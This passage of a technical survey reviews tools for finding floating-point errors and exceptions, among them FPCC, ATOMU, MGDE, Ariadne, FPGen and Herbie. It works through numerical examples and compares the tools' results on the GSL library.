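The final addition has an atomic condition of 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ for its first operand, because that operand is a tiny part of the sum. This factor cancels the magnification from the subtraction. If the program multiplied by 1 instead of adding 1, the chain condition would stay near 10¹⁶ and FPCC would rightly report the input.

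### FPCC's search and results

FPCC maximizes one number, the chain condition of the final result, whereas ATOMU runs a separate search for each operation. FPCC divides the input range into intervals, one for each power of two between about 10⁻⁷ and 10²⁶ and wider ones elsewhere. In each interval it runs DIRECT, an optimization method that repeatedly subdivides the interval and samples the most promising parts. It then refines the ten best inputs with a line search, which moves along the input axis while the chain condition rises. It reports every input with a chain condition above 10¹⁴.

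In three GSL functions that Yi and colleagues examined, the chain condition rose steadily towards an error-inducing input. The measured errors in the same regions jumped up and down from one double to the next, which can trap a search at a local maximum.

They compared the two tools on the same 88 functions and ran each 100 times:

| | FPCC | ATOMU |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked inputs with a significant error, 42 faulty functions | 100% | 73% |
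| All reported inputs with a significant error, same functions | 1,049 of 1,053 | 141 of 723 |
| Inputs reported for the other 46 functions | 0 | 303 |
| Average time per faulty function | 0.14 s | 0.30 s |

The four unconfirmed inputs from FPCC had relative errors above 10⁻⁴, just short of the threshold.

These results seem to contradict Zou and colleagues, who report no false positives for ATOMU on the same functions, but the two papers count differently. In their 2020 evaluation, Zou and colleagues checked ATOMU's candidates with mpmath and counted only inputs with a confirmed error as detections, while Yi and colleagues counted every candidate. The measurements agree well. A randomly chosen candidate for a faulty function was genuine 21% of the time in Zou and colleagues' paper and about 19.5% in Yi and colleagues'. The figures for top-ranked candidates are 74% and 73%, and the total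 numbers of candidates are 1,037 and 1,026.

The false alarms are a serious problem only when no reference is available, because a reference lets a developer check a dozen candidates in a fraction of a second. ATOMU reported inputs for 37 of the 46 harmless functions as well as for the 42 faulty ones. A developer who checked only the top-ranked input for each of these functions would find a significant error in about four cases out of ten, not 74%.

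FPCC's 1,049 confirmed inputs also represent far fewer faults than the number suggests. Yi and colleagues traced them to 43 places in the code, which they sorted into four kinds:

| Cause | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 5x² − 3 near x = 0.7746, in a Legendre polynomial | 20 |
| Inaccurate reduction of large angles | sine and cosine of arguments above about 823,550 | 12 |
| Rounded value of π | sin(πx) for whole numbers x, which should be 0 | 6 |
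| Operation near a point of high sensitivity | logarithm of a number close to 1 | 5 |

The second row shows why the counts are so uneven. To reduce a large angle, GSL subtracts multiples of π/4, which it stores to about 75 bits, too few for very large arguments. Almost any huge input therefore causes an error. The sine, cosine and sinc functions alone account for 332 of the 1,049 inputs.

ATOMU's 141 confirmed inputs covered the same 43 places, so FPCC raised fewer false alarms on these functions but found no additional faults.

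FPCC can also search programs with several inputs. On the original C versions of the 21 programs in the language-model study, it found significant errors in 17, more than FPGen or any of the models, with a time limit of 100 seconds per program compared with FPGen's two hours. FPCC's results were measured against the processor's 80-bit format, which has only 11 more bits of precision than a double. A difference above 0.1% between results in the two formats is good evidence of a fault, but the exact size of the error is less certain.

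### What chain conditions leave out

Yi and colleagues chose the threshold of 10¹⁴ empirically. A chain condition of about 5 × 10¹² is enough to magnify a typical rounding error to 0.1%. They raised this value by a factor of 20 because actual rounding errors vary, and they advise users to lower the threshold if smaller errors matter. A high threshold should produce few false alarms but miss more errors. This is consistent with the PI-detector evaluation, where FPCC missed far more inputs than it wrongly flagged.

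The propagation rule also leaves out the new rounding error of each operation, the term μ in the earlier formula, and follows only errors that enter with the inputs and constants. This usually does no harm, because a dangerous subtraction magnifies both kinds of error. In (1 − cos x)/x², however, the chain condition is large only because the rule gives the constant 1 the same chain condition as an uncertain input. The cosine's chain condition is 10⁻¹⁴ at x = 10⁻⁷, which almost exactly offsets the subtraction's magnification.

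Without the constant, FPCC's rule can miss a large error, as it does for cos x − cos 2x at x = 10⁻⁸. The exact value is 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶. In double precision, cos x rounds to 1 and cos 2x to 1 − 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the program returns 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, an error of 48%. The atomic conditions of the subtraction are about 4.5 × 10¹⁵, but the chain conditions of the two cosines are only 10⁻¹⁶ and 8 × 10⁻¹⁶. The rule therefore gives a final chain condition of about 4, far below the threshold. ATOMU would report this input because it checks the subtraction on its own.

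### Turning the search into an equation

Tan and colleagues argue that ATOMU and FPCC still depend too much on having a sample near a bad input. Their 2025 tool, MGDE, relies on the result of an operation approaching a known value, such as zero for subtraction, as the operation's atomic condition grows. MGDE can therefore solve an equation for the bad input instead of maximizing the atomic condition by trial and error. If the result grows without limit, as with the hyperbolic sine, MGDE sets the result's reciprocal to zero.

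It solves the equations with Newton's method. To find a zero of g, this method draws the tangent to the curve at the current point and moves to where the tangent meets the x-axis:

next x = x − g(x) / g′(x)

Tan and colleagues illustrate this with the program sin(x) − 0.4. The subtraction is dangerous where its result is near zero, so g(x) = sin(x) − 0.4 and g′(x) = cos(x). Starting from x = 1, the method proceeds as follows:

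| Step | x | sin(x) − 0.4 | Atomic condition for sin(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 0.18292 | −0.22 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.40472 | −6.2 × 10⁻³ | 63 |
| 3 | 0.41150690 | −9.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 44,000 |
| 4 | 0.41151684605 | −2.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| 5 | 0.411516846067488 | below 10⁻¹⁶ in size | above 10¹⁵ |

From the second step on, the number of correct digits roughly doubles each time. The relative error exceeds 0.1% only within about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the solution, and Newton's method reaches that range in five steps. A method that halves the interval each time, like BGRT, would need more than 40 steps. The first step lowers the atomic condition, so a search that accepted only improvements would have rejected it.

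How well Newton's method works depends on the starting point. At x = 1.57 in the same example, the tangent is almost flat, so the next value is about −752. MGDE therefore divides the range of doubles into 32 intervals and starts from a random point in each. It allows up to 20 steps and estimates g′ from the values of g on either side of the current point, so it needs no formula for the derivative.

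The method is also slow if the curve touches zero without crossing it. The difference 1 − cos x does this at x = 0, so each step only halves the distance to the zero. Starting from x = 1, twenty steps reach about 8 × 10⁻⁷, where the relative error is no more than about 0.02%. MGDE would catch this fault anyway with its settings, because one of the intervals runs from 0 to 10⁻¹⁰⁰, where 1 − cos x is always exactly zero in double precision.

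Many solutions are false alarms of the kind ATOMU produces, so MGDE filters them with PI-detector before reporting any. Checks against mpmath confirmed a significant error in 97.8% of the reported inputs.

### MGDE's results

Tan and colleagues compared MGDE with FPCC on the 88 GSL functions:

| | MGDE | FPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs | 89 | 48 |
| Functions with at least one bug | 44 | 29 |
| Error-inducing inputs | 219 | 380 |
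| Average time per function | 0.013 s | 0.085 s |

FPCC's count of faulty functions is 29 here and 42 in its own paper because Tan and colleagues filtered out any input for which GSL's error estimate was 10⁻⁶ or more. This removed all of FPCC's inputs for sine and cosine, for example. The filter makes sense if users check the estimates, but a program that doesn't check them can still encounter the errors that were filtered out.

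The two papers also define a bug differently. Yi and colleagues counted places in the code that they had identified as causes of error. Tan and colleagues counted every operation with an atomic condition above 10⁵ for which a small perturbation changed the output by more than one part in 10¹⁰. This criterion is easy to meet, and one input can trigger several such operations. The same rule applied to both tools, so the counts of 89 and 48 can be compared with each other, but not with Yi and colleagues' 43.

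Some of MGDE's additional bugs are doubtful. Three of its 44 functions are not among the 42 in which ATOMU and FPCC found significant errors: the natural logarithm, the logarithm of the absolute value, and the spherical Bessel function j₀. For each of the three, Yi and colleagues had checked an ATOMU input against mpmath and found an error no larger than ordinary rounding error.

An example in the MGDE paper suggests an explanation. The paper reports a relative error of 2.28 × 10⁻³ for sin(x) at x = 3.14159265358979. The double nearest to this decimal differs from it by 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is enough to produce the entire reported error. The error therefore comes from rounding the input, not from the sine routine. If the reference calculation used decimal inputs in the same way, the logarithm of an input near 1 would look badly wrong even though the program computes it correctly for the double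 it receives. This may have inflated the count for other functions, but it is unlikely to account for the whole gap of 41 bugs.

MGDE's results depend somewhat on its random starting points. It found between 83 and 96 bugs in each of 100 runs, and 71 bugs appeared in every run. Even the worst run found many more bugs than FPCC.

For functions with two inputs, MGDE uses a multivariable version of Newton's method. It found nine bugs in 18 such GSL functions, five of them in one Bessel function, and took 0.64 seconds per function. FPCC found none in 100 seconds per function. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this test may understate what FPCC can do, because they had to copy the functions into its framework and kept its original settings. They left out the 21 programs on which FPCC had done well, arguing that errors in simple sums are easy to produce, so there is no direct comparison of the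 two tools on programs with many inputs.

The other limits they state are that Newton's method may fail to converge and that results on GSL may not carry over to other software. *Agentic AI for Floating-Point Error Detection* (Defour, Taldir and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent system that uses language models for the task.

### Errors without a single cause

An error can also become large because several operations each magnify it moderately. Ten operations in a row, each with an atomic condition of 30, magnify an error by about 6 × 10¹⁴. FPCC can detect this because it multiplies the atomic conditions along the path. ATOMU would find no atomic condition above 30, and MGDE would search for an input that makes one of the ten results zero, which may not be the input that causes the large error.

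ATOMU, FPCC and MGDE miss errors that build up when no operation magnifies them, because they guide their searches only by the factors that multiply rounding errors. The formula for the final error includes such errors, since it adds a rounding error for every operation.

Suppose a program adds 1 to a single-precision total twenty million times, starting from zero. Absorption stops the total at 16,777,216, so the result is 16% too small. The two atomic conditions of each addition sum to 1, and so does the chain condition at every step. ATOMU and FPCC would report nothing, and MGDE would look for an input that makes the total zero, which is unrelated to the fault.

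Errors of this kind are a greater risk in long single-precision calculations than in double precision. Rounding alone can make a sum of positive numbers 0.1% wrong after about 17,000 additions in single precision, but only after about nine trillion in double precision. GSL's functions are short and use double precision, so they are a poor test for this weakness. The three tools' high success rates on them are therefore weak evidence of how the tools would do on long single-precision calculations.

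## Searching for overflow, division by zero and NaN

An exception either happens or doesn't, so a search has no gradual increase to follow. For example, GSL's dilogarithm routine squares negative arguments, and in double precision x × x overflows exactly when |x| is at least 2⁵¹², about 1.34 × 10¹⁵⁴. If a search scores inputs 1 for an overflow and 0 otherwise, −3 and −10¹⁵⁰ get the same score, although −10¹⁵⁰ is much closer to overflowing.

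### Turning an event into a distance

Zhoulai Fu and Zhendong Su address this problem in *Effective Floating-Point Analysis via Weak-Distance Minimization* (2019). A function W is a weak distance for an event if

- W(x) ≥ 0 for every input x, and
- W(x) = 0 exactly when x causes the event.

An input where W is zero causes the event, and if the true minimum of W is positive, no input does. As with Higham's searches, though, an optimizer may stop before reaching the true minimum.

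The two conditions don't guarantee that W decreases towards its zeros. For the overflow of x × x, an obvious choice of W is the largest double minus x × x, or 0 if the product overflows. This function meets both conditions, but when |x| is below about 10¹⁴⁶, x × x is too small to change the result of the subtraction in double precision. W therefore equals 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ for nearly three quarters of all doubles, and a search that starts among them has no slope to follow.

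A logarithm restores the slope:

W(x) = 1025 − log₂(x × x) if x × x is finite, and 0 if it overflows

The computed logarithm of a finite double is at most 1024, so W stays at 1 or above until the overflow occurs. Suppose a search starts at x = 3, multiplies x by 2, and squares the multiplier each time W falls:

| Step | Multiplier | x | W(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 3 | 1021.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 1019.8 |
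| 2 | 4 | 24 | 1015.8 |
| 3 | 16 | 384 | 1007.8 |
| 4 | 256 | 98,304 | 991.8 |
| … | | | |
| 8 | 2¹²⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁷⁷ | 511.8 |
| 9 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2.0 × 10¹⁵⁴ | 0 |

The search reaches the overflow in nine steps. With the difference-based W, every row but the last would have the same value.

Random bit patterns would also find this overflow quickly, because a quarter of all doubles overflow when squared. A distance is more useful when very few inputs cause the exception. Fu (2017) told GSL's developers in *Unexpected results in GSL's cosine function and airy_Ai function* that the Airy routine divides by zero at x = −1.842761151977744, and that the exception disappears if x changes slightly. Random testing would almost never hit that input, but a search could find it by minimizing the magnitude of the denominator. The same message reports that GSL's cosine returns −∞ at 8.1 × 10⁵⁰ and NaN at 4.2 ×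 10⁷⁰. *Effective Floating-Point Analysis via Weak-Distance Minimization* reports overflows and inconsistencies in GSL, including two bugs that the developers confirmed.

For division by zero, the denominator's absolute value is a safer distance than its square. The square underflows to zero when the denominator is smaller than about 10⁻¹⁶², so the search would stop at an input that doesn't cause the exception.

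### Exceptions behind other branches

An input often has to satisfy the conditions of several if-statements before the program reaches a risky operation. *Achieving High Coverage for Floating-point Code via Unconstrained Programming (Extended Version)* (Fu and Su, 2017) describes CoverMe, a tool that tries to reach every branch of a program. Like the path searches that Miller and Spooner proposed, CoverMe measures how far each condition is from holding. For a == b, the distance is (a − b)².

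In one example, a program adds 1 to x if x ≤ 1, squares x to get y, and then tests whether y equals 4. The distance (y − 4)² is zero when the input x is −3, 1 or 2. CoverMe looks for such zeros by basin hopping, which slides down to a local minimum, makes a random jump, and slides down again. It keeps the new minimum if it is lower, and sometimes accepts a higher one to escape a poor region.

On 40 functions from Sun's mathematical library Fdlibm, CoverMe reached 90.8% of branches on average and took 6.9 seconds per function. Random testing reached 38.0% and the fuzzer AFL 72.9%, although both were given ten times as long. Some of the branches CoverMe missed are unreachable. In other cases the minimizer stopped at a poor local minimum, or rounding errors in computing the distance hid a zero.

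Nested conditions can mislead a search even when the distance for each condition is sensible on its own. *Augmented Weak Distance for Fast and Accurate Bounds Checking* (Fu, Verbeek and Ravindran, 2025) gives the example of a program that tests whether the day is 20 and, if so, whether the month is 10. When the day is 20, the program replaces the distance (day − 20)² with (month − 10)². A search that starts at day 1, month 1 reaches day 19 with a distance of 1. At day 20 the distance rises to 81, so the search stays at day 19.

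They fix this by making progress through the program count for more than closeness to any one condition:

W = u × M + ln(1 + v)

Here u is the number of branches still to pass, v is the number of doubles between the two sides of the failed condition, and M is a constant larger than the logarithm's maximum. For doubles that maximum is about 44.4, so M = 50 would be enough. Passing one more branch now always lowers W.

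This formula needs a target path, so the tool lists the paths to the target and minimizes W for each one separately. Fu and colleagues explain why with a cotangent routine that returns 1/tan x, or 0 if tan x is 0, and ask which inputs make it return 0. The result shrinks smoothly as x approaches π/2, so the search moves toward that point. Near x = 0 the result is enormous, but at exactly x = 0 it is 0. They count both points as solutions, but in double precision only x = 0 is one. The double nearest π/2 gives about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, so a search that follows the shrinking result ends at an input that doesn't reach the target.

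On 40 small programs from a software verification competition, the method correctly classified the target as reachable in 17 and unreachable in 23. It took 0.55 seconds per program, while the model checker CBMC, which was also right every time, took 94 seconds. This comparison overstates the advantage of the search, whose "unreachable" verdicts mean only that it found no zero, whereas CBMC solves logical constraints that describe the program's arithmetic. On the 17 reachable cases, where running the program can confirm that the input reaches the target, CBMC averaged 31 seconds, so the search was about 57 times as fast, compared with 170 times across all 40 programs.

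The paper also reports minima as low as 0.1 for unreachable targets. The formula's smallest non-zero value is ln 2, about 0.69, so the experiments apparently used a different distance.

### Solving for the exception

Barr, Vo and colleagues (2013), in *Automatic Detection of Floating-Point Exceptions*, replace gradual search with equation solving. Their tool, Ariadne, inserts an explicit test before each risky operation and then solves for an input that passes the test. A division x / y gets four tests, where Ω is the largest double and λ the smallest positive normal one:

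| Test | Exception |
|---|---|
| x = 0 and y = 0 | Invalid operation (NaN) |
| x ≠ 0 and y = 0 | Division by zero |
| \|x\| > \|y\| × Ω | Overflow |
| 0 < \|x\| < \|y\| × λ | Underflow |

Ariadne then treats the program's variables as real numbers and proceeds as follows:

1. It follows a path through the program by symbolic execution, with the inputs as unknowns, and collects the conditions an input must meet to reach the test and pass it.
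2. If a condition contains several unknowns, it gives random values to all but one.
3. It finds the roots of the remaining polynomial, which divide the number line into intervals where the condition either holds or fails.
4. It picks a number from a suitable interval and rounds it to a neighbouring double.
5. It runs the original program on that double and reports the input only if the exception occurs.

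The product x × x overflows when x² > Ω. The boundaries are at x = ±1.34 × 10¹⁵⁴, so any double clearly beyond either one causes an overflow. Conditions in real code are harder to solve. In GSL, 81% of the solver's queries were nonlinear and 73% had several variables. On a random sample of 10,000 queries, Ariadne's solver resolved 9,119, while nlsat, a general nonlinear solver of the time, resolved 5,248.

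Solving over the real numbers ignores rounding. Barr and colleagues argue that this rarely matters, because if one input triggers an exception, many neighbouring inputs usually do too, and some of them trigger it in both real and floating-point arithmetic. Step 5 removes false alarms. For example, x = Ω satisfies x + 1 > Ω over the real numbers, but in floating point the sum rounds to Ω and does not overflow.

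A solver that works over the reals misses exceptions that exist only because of rounding, and no later step can recover them. Fu and colleagues give a program that adds the whole numbers from 1 up to the integer part of x, then adds the fractional part of x, and tests whether the total is 11. In real arithmetic the total is never 11, because it is below 11 when x is less than 5 and at least 15 otherwise. In double precision, the last double before 5 gives 10 plus a fraction just below 1, and the sum rounds to 11. A search that minimized the distance to 11 found this input. If the program then divided by the total minus 11, a solver over the reals would miss the division by zero.

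Some paths can be taken in floating-point arithmetic but not in real arithmetic. Bagnara and colleagues pair the impossible path described earlier with its opposite, a path that requires x > 0 and x + 10¹² = 10¹². No real number satisfies both conditions, but in single precision every x between 0 and about 32,768 does. Ariadne would treat this path as impossible and never examine the operations on it.

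### Ariadne's results on GSL

Barr and colleagues ran Ariadne on 467 GSL functions and found exceptions in 315 of them. They count 2,091 pairs of an input and a place in the code where it causes an exception:

| Exception | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Overflow or underflow | about 1,920 |
| Invalid operation | 125 |
| Division by zero | 44 |

One division by zero occurs 122 lines into the calculation of a conical function, where the code divides by √(x − 1) × √(x + 1). This product is zero at x = 1.

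The total of 2,091 overstates the number of faults. The researchers ran the analysis eight times with different limits on loops, and 1,183 of the pairs appeared in only one run. Most of these are new inputs for exceptions that other runs had also found. The breakdown by run implies about 700 distinct places in the code where exceptions occur, which is still a large number for a mature library.

Ariadne can't show that a function is free of exceptions. It may reject a path because the random values from step 2 happen to make the remaining condition impossible. In a test on 1% of the queries, trying a million sets of random values instead of one made 8% of the "impossible" queries solvable. Such a small gain from so many more tries supports the claim that exceptions usually have many triggering inputs.

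### Precision loss as a branch

The same trick works for rounding errors if a tool can describe the conditions that produce them. FPGen, the tool that the language-model study used for comparison, does this with two tests around an addition or subtraction. Guo and Rubio-González (2020), in *Efficient Generation of Error-Inducing Floating-Point Inputs via Symbolic Execution*, define them as follows:

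- Precision loss: the exponents of the two operands differ by at least 32, so the smaller operand loses most of its digits.
- Cancellation: the exponent of the result is at least 40 below that of the larger operand.

An input that causes precision loss in one operation and cancellation in a later one is likely to give a large error. In the researchers' hand-made example, a program adds −98, −1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵, 98 and 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ in that order. The first addition loses −1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ completely, and the second cancels −98 and 98. The program returns 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵, but the exact sum is −10⁻¹⁶, so the relative error is 12 (1,200%).

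FPGen inserts the tests as branches and uses symbolic execution to find inputs that reach them. Unlike Ariadne, it has to solve constraints over floating-point numbers, because precision loss doesn't exist in real arithmetic. This is slow, and the tests make it slower by splitting every operation into three cases: precision loss, cancellation or neither. Twenty tested operations could produce 3²⁰ paths, or about 3.5 billion.

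Guo and Rubio-González therefore test only selected additions in a program's main loop. They also fix many of the inputs, as the language-model study later did, and solve for the rest. If the solver runs out of time, FPGen fixes half of the remaining variables and tries again. FPGen compares exponents with bitwise operations because an ordinary absolute-value function would add another branch.

The evaluation of FPGen used the C versions of the programs in the language-model study. In three summation programs, random search and S3FP each tried more than 500,000 arrays without finding any error. The inputs were single-precision numbers, and double precision can usually hold their sum exactly unless their sizes differ greatly. FPGen found relative errors of 1 in two of the three programs.

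According to the paper, FPGen triggered errors in 20 of the 21 programs, but that count includes errors as small as 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶. The earlier comparison with language models counted only the nine programs with errors above 0.1%. On three GSL statistics routines, FPGen found far smaller errors than S3FP because it ran out of time before reaching a path with a large error. For one weighted-variance routine, its highest error was 2.3 × 10⁻¹², compared with 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ for S3FP.

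Solving exact floating-point constraints also takes CBMC much longer as programs perform more steps. In the comparison by Fu and colleagues, it averaged 16 seconds on programs that perform one step of Newton's method, 98 seconds for two steps and 242 seconds for three. The distance-based search took about 0.55 seconds in all three groups, because it only has to run the program.

### Closed libraries and machine-learning code

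Ariadne and FPGen need the program's source code or a compiled form that they can modify. Code for graphics processors (GPUs) often calls vendor libraries whose source is not public. NVIDIA's GPUs also raise no signal when an exception occurs, so a tester has to look for infinity or NaN in the results. Laguna (2023) lists exceptions, along with new hardware and compiler optimizations, among the reasons numerical programs give different results on different systems.

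Xscope, which Laguna and Ganesh Gopalakrishnan presented in 2022, searches GPU functions with Bayesian optimization. This method fits a statistical model to the outputs seen so far and uses it to choose the next input, favouring inputs whose predicted score is good or very uncertain. It suits functions that are slow to run because it is designed to get as much information as possible from each call.

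A search that uses only a function's outputs can follow a result that grows towards infinity, but it can't detect an exception that doesn't affect the output. For example, if a function computes 1 + 1/(x × x), an overflow in x × x makes the fraction zero and the function returns 1. This is the correctly rounded answer, but if the overflow also disabled a check elsewhere in the program, the search would still miss it.

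Machine-learning software offers more information, because it can already compute how each output changes with each input. GRIST (2021) and RANUM (2023) use such gradients to look for numerical failures. A small classifier shows the principle. Suppose it computes two scores, a and b, and turns them into a probability:

p = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

In single precision, eᵃ overflows when a exceeds about 88.7, and p becomes ∞/∞, which is NaN. If a = 3x₁ − 4x₂, its gradient is (3, −4). A search that starts from x₁ = x₂ = 1, where a = −1, and moves 3.6 times the gradient reaches x₁ = 11.8 and x₂ = −13.4, where a = 89 and the classifier returns NaN. Subtracting the larger score from both scores before taking exponentials avoids the overflow without changing the exact value of p.

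Gradients, like other distances, fail when the program is flat. A step function has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which gives the search no direction even if the exception is close. The overflow in the example also depends on which inputs are allowed. If x₁ and x₂ are pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, a can't exceed 3, and the overflow never happens.

### Which exceptions matter

Whether a reported exception is a fault often depends on such limits on the inputs, called preconditions. In 2010 the Ariadne group sent some early findings to GSL's maintainers. Two of the functions listed divide by zero at x = 0 and take an invalid square root at x = −1. In his reply, *Potential Bugs?*, Gough (2010) explained that only GSL's own code can call them, and only with x above 1 or 2. Outside code can call two others, but they are undocumented, and the library uses them only for x of at least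 1,000.

Barr and colleagues estimated how often Ariadne's findings violate a function's preconditions by checking 20 of the 315 functions, chosen at random. They judged that nine findings did. They give the rate as 9 in 77, or 12%, but the counts in their breakdown add up to 87, which makes it 10%. The true share could be higher, because 12 of the 20 functions had no documented preconditions and the researchers accepted all 64 findings for those functions.

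An exception can also be harmless on valid inputs. One of GSL's Bessel functions computes 32/(y × y) − 1, and for very large y the product overflows to infinity. The fraction then becomes 0 and the result is −1, which is correct. Gough still called it a bug, because writing the fraction as (32/y)/y avoids the overflow.

Other overflows cannot be avoided in double precision. For example, GSL's third Legendre polynomial overflows at x = −6 × 10¹⁵³, where the exact value, about −5 × 10⁴⁶¹, is too large for a double. Barr and colleagues identify potentially avoidable exceptions by repeating the calculation with exact fractions. If the final result fits the normal range of doubles, a better formula might avoid the exception. By this test, 98 of 155 overflows and 180 of 217 underflows were potentially avoidable.

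A stricter test counts an exception only if the user gets a bad answer without a warning. 易 (2020), in *Report floating-point exceptions and supply fix suggestions in 30 special functions*, required, among other conditions, that GSL return infinity or NaN while reporting success. Thirty functions in GSL 2.6 had exceptions that met the criteria. This rule excludes the harmless Bessel overflow, but it also excludes underflows that return a plausible wrong number.

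When the valid range is known, exact constraint solving can show that an exception is impossible, which a search cannot do. Bagnara and colleagues analysed camera-control code from an aircraft autopilot, in which the programmer sets the camera's neutral angle as a constant. Their solver proved that no input to the function could cause an overflow or another run-time error when the constant was 5 or 45 degrees. However, the code's checks also allow a constant of about 1.9 × 10⁴⁰, and a subtraction then produces infinity.

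## Herbie and the rewriting of inaccurate expressions

The searches described so far vary the input to a fixed program, whereas Herbie varies the program and keeps a fixed sample of inputs. The user enters a mathematical expression, and Herbie looks for another with the same value over the real numbers that loses less accuracy in floating-point arithmetic. *Automatically Improving Accuracy for Floating Point Expressions* (Panchekha, Sanchez-Stern and colleagues, 2015) describes the first version.

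### A worked example

The expression √(x + 1) − √x loses digits when x is large, because the two roots are almost equal. Multiplying and dividing it by the sum of the roots gives

1 / (√(x + 1) + √x)

which has the same exact value and no subtraction. At x = 10¹⁴ the two versions run as follows in double precision:

| | √(x + 1) − √x | 1 / (√(x + 1) + √x) |
|---|---|---|
| √(x + 1) | 10,000,000.0000000503 | 10,000,000.0000000503 |
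| √x | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Difference or sum | 5.0291 × 10⁻⁸ | 20,000,000.0000000522 |
| Result | 5.0291 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.999999999999987 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Relative error | 0.58% | 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Bits of error | 45.3 | 0 |

Doubles near 10⁷ are 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ apart. The exact square root of x + 1 is 26.84 of these gaps above 10⁷, which rounds to 27 gaps. Both versions contain this rounding error, which is large compared with a difference of 5 × 10⁻⁸ but negligible compared with a sum of 20 million.

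The last row gives the bits of error, Herbie's own measure. This is the base-2 logarithm of the number of doubles from the computed result to the correct one, counting both ends. It is 0 when the two are the same double and can approach 64 when they are very far apart. A relative error of 0.1% is about 42 or 43 bits. An overflow to infinity counts like any other wrong answer. The measure also works when the exact result is zero, so a program that returns 1 instead of 0 has about 62 bits of error.

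### The search for a better program

The 2015 version of Herbie works in seven steps:

1. **Sample inputs.** Herbie draws 256 random bit patterns, so very large and very small numbers are as likely as ordinary ones.
2. **Compute the correct answers.** It evaluates the expression with MPFR and raises the precision until the first 64 bits of every answer stop changing. Rival's intervals do this job in later versions.
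3. **Find the operation that loses accuracy.** For each operation, Herbie computes the operands exactly, rounds them to doubles, applies the operation, and compares the outcome with the exact one. It picks the four operations with the highest average error.
4. **Rewrite.** It applies algebraic rules at those operations and simplifies the results.
5. **Expand in series.** It also generates short polynomial approximations for inputs near zero or infinity.
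6. **Prune.** It keeps a candidate only if that candidate is among the best on at least one sampled input, and then starts again from step 3 with one of the survivors.
7. **Join.** After three rounds, it combines the surviving candidates with if-statements.

In the square-root example, step 3 picks out the subtraction, since each square root is accurate on its own. One of Herbie's 126 rules then replaces a − b with (a² − b²)/(a + b). The numerator becomes (x + 1) − x, which simplifies to 1.

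Some repairs need several rewrites before accuracy improves. For example, 1/(x − 1) − 2/x + 1/(x + 1) equals 2/(x³ − x), but Herbie has to put all three fractions over a common denominator before anything cancels. A search that tried one rule at a time could discard the first step because it doesn't improve accuracy. Herbie therefore rewrites the parts of an expression until a rule fits the whole, and treats the sequence as a single change.

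Series expansions can improve accuracy when no rearrangement of the expression does. Near zero, eˣ − 1 suffers cancellation, and Herbie can replace it with x + x²/2 + x³/6. When |x| is below about 10⁻⁵, the omitted terms are smaller than a rounding error. But at x = 1 the polynomial is 3% too small, so the program needs a branch that uses it only near zero.

For one root of the quadratic equation, Herbie produced a program with three branches:

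| Range of b | Formula |
|---|---|
| b < 0 | (4ac / (−b + √(b² − 4ac))) / 2a |
| 0 ≤ b ≤ 10¹²⁷ | (−b − √(b² − 4ac)) / 2a |
| b > 10¹²⁷ | −b/a + c/b |

The first row removes the cancellation for negative b, as Goldberg's rewrite does, and the last avoids the overflow of b². Herbie chooses the boundaries from the sampled inputs and refines them by binary search. To avoid overfitting the sample, it adds a branch only if doing so lowers the average error by at least one bit.

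### The Hamming problems

Panchekha and colleagues tested Herbie on 28 problems and examples from Richard Hamming's textbook *Numerical Methods for Scientists and Engineers*. On 100,000 fresh random inputs per problem, Herbie improved average accuracy by at least one bit on every problem and by up to 60 bits on some. Hamming gives solutions for 11 of them, and Herbie's was more accurate than his in three cases, less accurate in two, and equally accurate in six. Herbie's changes made the median program 40% slower.

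Herbie found no improvement for one problem, ∛(x + 1) − ∛x, until the researchers added rules for the difference of two cubes, because its search can only combine identities it already has.

Herbie reduced the maximum error less than the average error. The researchers sampled millions of inputs for each program and found that the maximum error fell by more than one bit in only seven of the 28 programs. In single precision, they could check every input for four programs. The maximum error fell from 29.8 bits to 2 for √(x + 1) − √x, but only from 29.5 to 29.0 for another of the four. A large gain in average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that no inputs with large errors remain.

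They also collected 118 formulas from physics papers, mathematical definitions and approximations to special functions. Of these, 75 had significant inaccuracies, and Herbie improved 54 of the 75. The researchers had not checked whether the inaccuracies occur for realistic inputs.

Some real projects did have such faults. The JavaScript library Math.js computed the real part of the square root of x + iy as

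½ √(2 (√(x² + y²) + x))

For x = −1 and y = 10⁻⁹, the inner root rounds to 1 and the formula returns 0 instead of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. For negative x, Herbie replaced the sum √(x² + y²) + x with y² / (√(x² + y²) − x). The Math.js developers accepted this patch and another for the library's complex sine, complex cosine and hyperbolic sine. A machine-learning researcher used Herbie on an update rule in a clustering program. The original formula had about 17 bits of error, the researcher's own rewrite had 10, and Herbie's had 4.

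Herbie also led to fixes in Rust's standard library and Racket's math library, according to *Herbie, the Numerical Compiler*, a post by PLSE, the University of Washington group that develops the tool. Rust computed the inverse hyperbolic sine as log(|x| + √(x² + 1)). At x = 10⁻¹⁷ the logarithm's argument rounds to 1, so the function returned 0.

### E-graphs, speed and target machines

The order of rewrites matters, because one rule can destroy the pattern that another rule matches. An e-graph avoids this by storing many equivalent expressions. It groups them into classes of equal value, and each operation takes whole classes as its operands instead of particular expressions. If an expression has ten parts with two forms each, the e-graph stores 20 forms, which together represent 1,024 programs. Applying a rule adds a new form without deleting the old one, so other rules can still match the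 old form.

The first version of Herbie used e-graphs only to simplify expressions. *egg* (2020) reports that simplification took most of Herbie's running time unless the developers limited the size of the graph. The paper introduced a faster e-graph library, which Herbie adopted. Newer versions also use e-graphs for the main search, and the number of rules had grown to 325 by the time of *Target-Aware Implementation of Real Expressions* (Saiki, Ponce and colleagues, 2024).

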